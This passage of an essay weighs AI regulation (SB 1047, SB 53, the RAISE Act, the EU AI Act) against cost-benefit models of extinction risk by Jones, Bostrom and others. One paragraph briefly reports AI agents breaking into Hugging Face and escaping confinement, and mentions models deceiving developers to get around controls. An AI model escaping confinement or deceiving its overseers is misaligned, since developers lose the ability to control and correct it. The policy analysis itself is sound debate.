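Andreessen's last argument about effectiveness is that the wrong people will write the rules. He borrows a model that the economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983, using the example of laws that close liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, which gives politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers support them because they can then sell illegal liquor without competition from legal stores. Andreessen casts people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and company heads who want protection from competitors as the bootleggers, and he says the bootleggers usually win.

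His evidence is that the biggest American banks kept growing after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. This is thin support, because some of their growth came from mergers during the 2008 crisis, before the act existed, and the banks lobbied hard against much of the act.

The model predicts that the leading AI companies will support regulation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, seemed to confirm this in May 2023, when he told the US Senate that he favored licensing the most powerful models. But when California legislators wrote an actual bill, SB 1047, in 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, as did a16z. Anthropic gave it guarded approval after amendments, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by technology companies, complained that the bill would make developers "engage in speculative fiction".

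A subtler form of Yandle's model still applies. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder California bill, SB 53, which required large developers to publish the kind of safety policy that Anthropic already had. A company loses little from a rule it already follows and may gain if the rule burdens its rivals. Such a rule could still be worth having, since Yandle's model only helps explain why laws pass.

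The comparison to Baptists and bootleggers fits Andreessen's side at least as well. His firm, a16z, has invested in AI developers including OpenAI, xAI and the French company Mistral, and stands to profit if they face fewer rules. The manifesto's talk of lives saved supplies the Baptists' moral cause. In August 2025 a16z and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI laws and said it raised $125 million that year. Its first announced target for the 2026 elections was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favor AI safeguards.

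### What the laws require, and what they cost

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. He signed SB 53 a year later. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Bores's bill, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. In the European Union, duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, began in August 2025.

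| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train, and of some costly modified versions | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, reasonable care to prevent critical harm, yearly outside audit | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeats |
| SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety plan and model reports, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
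| RAISE Act | Large developers, with a revenue threshold like SB 53's | Published safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, $3 million for repeats |
| EU AI Act | All providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ calculations | Technical documentation and copyright policy for most; testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security for the largest | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

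LeCun, then at Meta, campaigned against SB 1047. He argued that governments should regulate products rather than research, and that the bill would make companies afraid to release models openly for others to modify. That fear had some basis, because a developer could be responsible if others used a lightly modified copy of its model to cause critical harm, which the bill defined as including mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Developers also can't shut down other people's copies of an openly released model, but the bill's shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control.

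SB 53 imposes no shutdown duty, requires no outside audit and creates no new liability for what users do. Andreessen and Horowitz's worry about small startups hardly applies to it, since most of its duties start at $500 million in revenue.

There is no well-established estimate of what a developer would have to spend to comply with SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The California Chamber of Commerce said SB 1047 would "inevitably" discourage innovation, but gave no figure. In 2021, the European Commission estimated costs of roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical "high-risk" system, such as software for screening job applicants. Legislators added the duties for general-purpose models later, so the estimate does not cover them.

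The nearest comparison is a federal reporting rule for large AI developers, proposed in 2024. Will Rinehart, a critic of such rules, estimated that it would take each company up to 1,140 hours, a little over half a year of work for one employee. Complying with the state laws could easily take more. If a company needed 20 full-time staff at $300,000 a year each, it would spend $6 million a year. That is 1.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company subject to SB 53's main duties, and far less for the leading ones. Delay could cost society much more than paperwork, as Nordhaus's figure implies, but neither state law requires a developer to get government permission before releasing a model. The EU's testing duties could cause longer delays, which nobody has measured well.

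SB 53 is more open to the criticism that it achieves little. It requires developers to report a loss of control over a model if someone dies or is injured, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only where this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could plausibly have argued that it did not have to report the break-in to California, even though it was the clearest case yet of AI agents escaping confinement. Opponents can cite this gap as proof that the law is useless, though legislators could close it by widening the definition of a reportable incident, which would mean a few more reports.

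## How low the odds must be before precaution stops paying

### The sum at LeCun's odds

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.01 percent, or one in 10,000, the upper limit of LeCun's estimate. To weigh that against the cost of a rule, we need a dollar value for the lives at risk. US regulators value preventing one death at about $10 million, a figure economists call the value of a statistical life. This figure comes largely from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

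So removing all of LeCun's risk is worth $1,000 to each American, or about $340 billion to the country. A rule that removes 1 percent of the risk is worth up to $3.4 billion. By the rough guess in the previous section, a company might spend $6 million a year complying with a state safety law. If ten companies did so for ten years, they would spend $600 million, and the law would pay for itself by removing about 0.2 percent of the risk. Gilson (2026) puts 1 percent of US GDP at more than $310 billion, so a pause that cost the country that much would have to remove over 90 percent of the risk to pay for itself.

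These calculations leave out people in other countries and future generations, which would strengthen the case for a law, and any delay to useful AI, which would weaken it. Nobody has measured what share of the risk a given law removes. But 0.2 percent is a small share, and LeCun's odds alone can't show that a cheap law would remove less than that.

### What governments pay to watch for asteroids

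Governments already spend money on protection from asteroids, which LeCun has said are more likely than AI to wipe us out. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find at least 90 percent of the near-Earth objects 140 meters or more across. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path. In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) estimates that the United States spent less than $2 billion on this work from 2015 to 2024, and about $300 million in 2025.

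She puts the yearly chance of an impact that might cause the "possible collapse of civilization" at about one in 700,000. Over a century that comes to about one in 7,000, slightly above LeCun's 0.01 percent. Ord's figure of one in a million per century is much lower, partly because he counts only impacts from which humanity would never recover. With either figure, someone who ranks AI below asteroids is comparing it to a danger that the US government spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year to reduce. Some of that money is for smaller asteroids that could destroy a city, but AI rules would also prevent some smaller disasters.

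The skeptics can use Chevalier's numbers too. She guesses that the program has halved the danger to Americans, at a cost of about $3 billion over ten years. That implies a value of only $750,000 per American life, less than a tenth of the figure regulators use. If this is all the public will pay to prevent such disasters, eliminating LeCun's risk is worth about $25 billion rather than $340 billion, and the $600 million law would have to remove a little over 2 percent of the risk to justify its cost. But low spending may not reflect what people want. Chevalier suggests that the public finds small probabilities hard to judge and that countries rely on one another to pay. In a 2023 survey she cites, only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defense.

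### Jones's model of safety spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to estimate how much a whole society should spend on AI safety. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and lowering a one-time risk of extinction. The extinction either happens at the end of a set period or never does. Each extra dollar of safety spending reduces the risk by less than the one before, and no amount of money removes it entirely. Jones counts only people alive today.

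In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1 percent if nobody spends anything, money can remove at most half of it, and the period lasts ten years. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He values a life at $10 million, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. He lowers that to about 120 because the survivors will be ten years older and he discounts the future slightly. Multiplying 120 by the removable risk of half a percent gives 0.6, so the most people would rationally give up to eliminate that risk, their willingness to pay, is 60 percent of one year's GDP.

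Jones concludes that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for the ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. He then ran 10 million simulations with randomly varied inputs, including an initial risk from zero to 2 percent, and the best spending level averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

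In a third of the simulations, however, the best amount to spend was zero. Jones derives an approximate condition for this:

effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and he measures willingness to pay in years of GDP. At the baseline risk of 1 percent, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and spending is worthwhile because this is above 1. Willingness to pay shrinks in proportion to the risk, so the product falls to 1 at a risk of about a third of 1 percent, or 0.24 percent by his exact formula. This is the break-even probability, at which precaution just repays its cost. At LeCun's 0.01 percent, the product is only 0.03, and society should spend nothing.

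This result differs from the earlier calculation, in which a cheap law could be worth its cost at the same odds, because Jones assumes that safety is very expensive. With his inputs, lowering the total risk by one hundredth costs 2.9 percent of a year's GDP, or about $900 billion. At LeCun's odds, that reduction is worth $3.4 billion, so it isn't worth buying at that price, but it might well be at $600 million.

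Jones's own result conflicts with the same arithmetic. Lowering a 1 percent risk by one hundredth, to 0.99 percent, is worth $340 billion, far less than $900 billion. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years comes to about $134,000 per American, while cutting the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent is worth about $33,000 to each of them. The cause appears to be that Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but the spending in ten-year periods, which makes safety look ten times cheaper than he intended. With both in years, the baseline product is 0.3 instead of 3, and spending pays only if the risk is above roughly 2 to 3 percent. His case for spending at least 1 percent of GDP therefore holds only if the odds are higher than his baseline or safety is cheaper.

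Safety could plausibly be cheaper than Jones assumes. Jones infers what the first dollar would achieve from a guess about what a whole year's GDP would achieve, but the first measures taken are usually the easiest. The economist Joshua Gans disagrees, writing that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI down dramatically. That may be true of a system far smarter than people, but OpenAI's experience with its ordinary product safeguards suggests that some useful precautions for present systems cost very little.

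### What risk is worth taking for faster growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks what chance of extinction people should accept in return for AI's potential benefits. He supposes that AI raises economic growth from 2 percent to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. The answer depends on how fast extra income loses its value. Under log utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. With greater risk aversion, well-being approaches a ceiling, so people who are already comfortable gain little from becoming much richer, while they could still lose their lives.

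The table gives the highest risk of extinction that Jones finds worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 (log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In a simpler version of the model with log utility, people accept a 1 percent risk of catastrophe every year for 40 years, or 33 percent in total, while their consumption rises 55-fold. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, they should not use the AI at all.

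The last column matters most for Andreessen's case, which depends on lives saved. In Jones's model, extra years of life do not lose value the way extra income does, so even cautious people should accept a risk of more than one in four if AI would halve the death rate. LeCun's estimate of 0.01 percent is far below every limit in the table. The AI Impacts survey's median of 5 percent is slightly above the limit for people with a risk aversion of 2, unless AI also lengthens their lives.

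*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner 2026) sets much stricter limits. In its baseline, a planner acting for humanity should accept a one-time extinction risk only if it is below 0.28 percent, even though AI raises growth to 30 percent a year. With a risk aversion of 2, the limit falls to about 0.001 percent, so even LeCun's estimate would be too high. But these limits depend heavily on how the two economists value life. Jones's thresholds are the better guide because he values a year of life at six times a year's consumption, based on figures US regulators use, whereas Growiec and Prettner's baseline results imply a value of more than 400 times.

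Growiec and Prettner also conclude that, at LeCun's odds, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year. That calculation starts after AI has taken over the world's main decisions, and it assumes a risk of about 2 percent from then on. They reconcile this with LeCun's 0.01 percent by assuming that a takeover is itself very unlikely. The 10 percent therefore applies to a world that LeCun does not expect, and we can infer little from it about how much to give up for safety now.

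### Bostrom's case for accepting high odds

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting, although his earlier work did much to persuade people that AI might cause human extinction. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist now, all of whom will eventually die if nothing changes. For them, he argues, building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal illness than like Russian roulette.

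He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Launching gives people a longer expected life, adjusted for its quality, if the chance that it kills everyone is below

1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. Suppose quality stays the same and remaining life expectancy rises from 40 years to 1,400, which is roughly what people would have if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever. The limit is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If life expectancy rises only to 60 years, it is 33 percent.

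Many people who want precaution would accept a delay, so Bostrom also calculates how long to postpone launch while researchers make the system safer. The average person in his model has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying in any year, and waiting is worthwhile only while it lowers the risk from AI by roughly as much. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, his formula gives no delay for a risk below about 19 percent, eight months for 20 percent, and nine years for 50 percent. Most of the delays he finds are short. Long ones make sense only when the risk starts very high and safety improves at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if progress is very slow and need not last long if it is very fast.

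By Bostrom's numbers, even mild rules are hard to justify at LeCun's odds. If success means living 1,400 years, removing one hundredth of a 0.01 percent risk would add about half a day to each person's life expectancy. A delay of just over 20 minutes would cancel that gain. A skeptic who shares Bostrom's hopes for medicine should therefore worry far more about the delay a rule causes than about the paperwork it requires.

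None of this counts against rules that reduce the risk without delaying superintelligence. On Bostrom's assumptions, such a rule would add 14 years to everyone's life expectancy if it lowered the risk from 20 percent to 19 percent. He defends accepting high odds of catastrophe when the alternative is to go without superintelligence or wait too long for it. That does not justify leaving in place a risk that developers could remove during development.

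Bostrom favors some precaution. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should reach the capability quickly, then be ready to pause briefly before full deployment, when they can study the real system. Safety tests improve the outcome in his model because developers can launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it fails. He also warns that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. A badly designed pause could, for example, push the work into military programs or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban.

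In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the conclusion reckless and thinks the caveats let Bostrom disown it. He objects that most people care about what happens after they die, which a calculation about the welfare of existing people leaves out. He also criticizes Bostrom for not discussing consent, and argues that nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees.

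Häggström is right that the result depends on whom we count, but counting future people does not always favor caution. Jones found that if AI only increases wealth, the acceptable risk falls toward zero as the future gets more weight. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 percent, because future people would live longer too. Consent is a problem for both sides, since a long pause would also impose a risk of death on people who never agreed to wait.

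### Tiny probabilities and irreversible mistakes

All these calculations multiply a probability by a loss, and philosophers have long doubted that this works when the probability is tiny and the loss enormous. Bostrom himself wrote a well-known version of the problem, called Pascal's mugging, in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a fabulous reward the next day. Pascal is almost certain the mugger is lying, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until the expected value favors handing over the wallet. Most people conclude that Pascal should keep his money and that expected value reasoning fails in such extreme cases.

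Some arguments about extinction do resemble the mugger's offer. Häggström quotes a 2013 claim by Bostrom that lowering existential risk by "one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. That claim depends on the vast number of people who might live in the future, whereas the sum at LeCun's odds counts only Americans alive today and values them as regulators do for any other hazard. Regulators also already work with probabilities around one in 10,000. The US Environmental Protection Agency generally treats a lifetime cancer risk above that level as grounds for cleaning up a contaminated site.

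The objection is much stronger at one in a million, the odds that LeCun's asteroid remark implies if we use Ord's figure. A rule that cut that risk by 1% would have a one-in-100-million chance of saving humanity. Nobody could tell whether such a rule lowered the risk or slightly raised it, perhaps by giving a careless developer the lead. At those odds, we should judge a rule by the ordinary harms it prevents.

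The other dispute is about timing. McGinnis would have regulators wait until they know more, which is good advice when they can correct a mistake later. As Jones notes, however, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed in 2024 that delaying adoption of a technology with large benefits and large costs can be best if the costs are irreversible. Extinction can't be undone, but a society that adopts AI slowly can speed up once it has good evidence of safety.

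But if a pause delays a cure, the deaths of people who miss it are irreversible too, and the pause itself may be hard to lift. This weakens irreversibility as an argument for a general slowdown. Irreversibility is a better argument for requiring testing and incident reports, which produce the knowledge that McGinnis wants regulators to wait for. Without such rules, regulators depend on what companies choose to publish, and a company has little reason to volunteer evidence that its product is dangerous.
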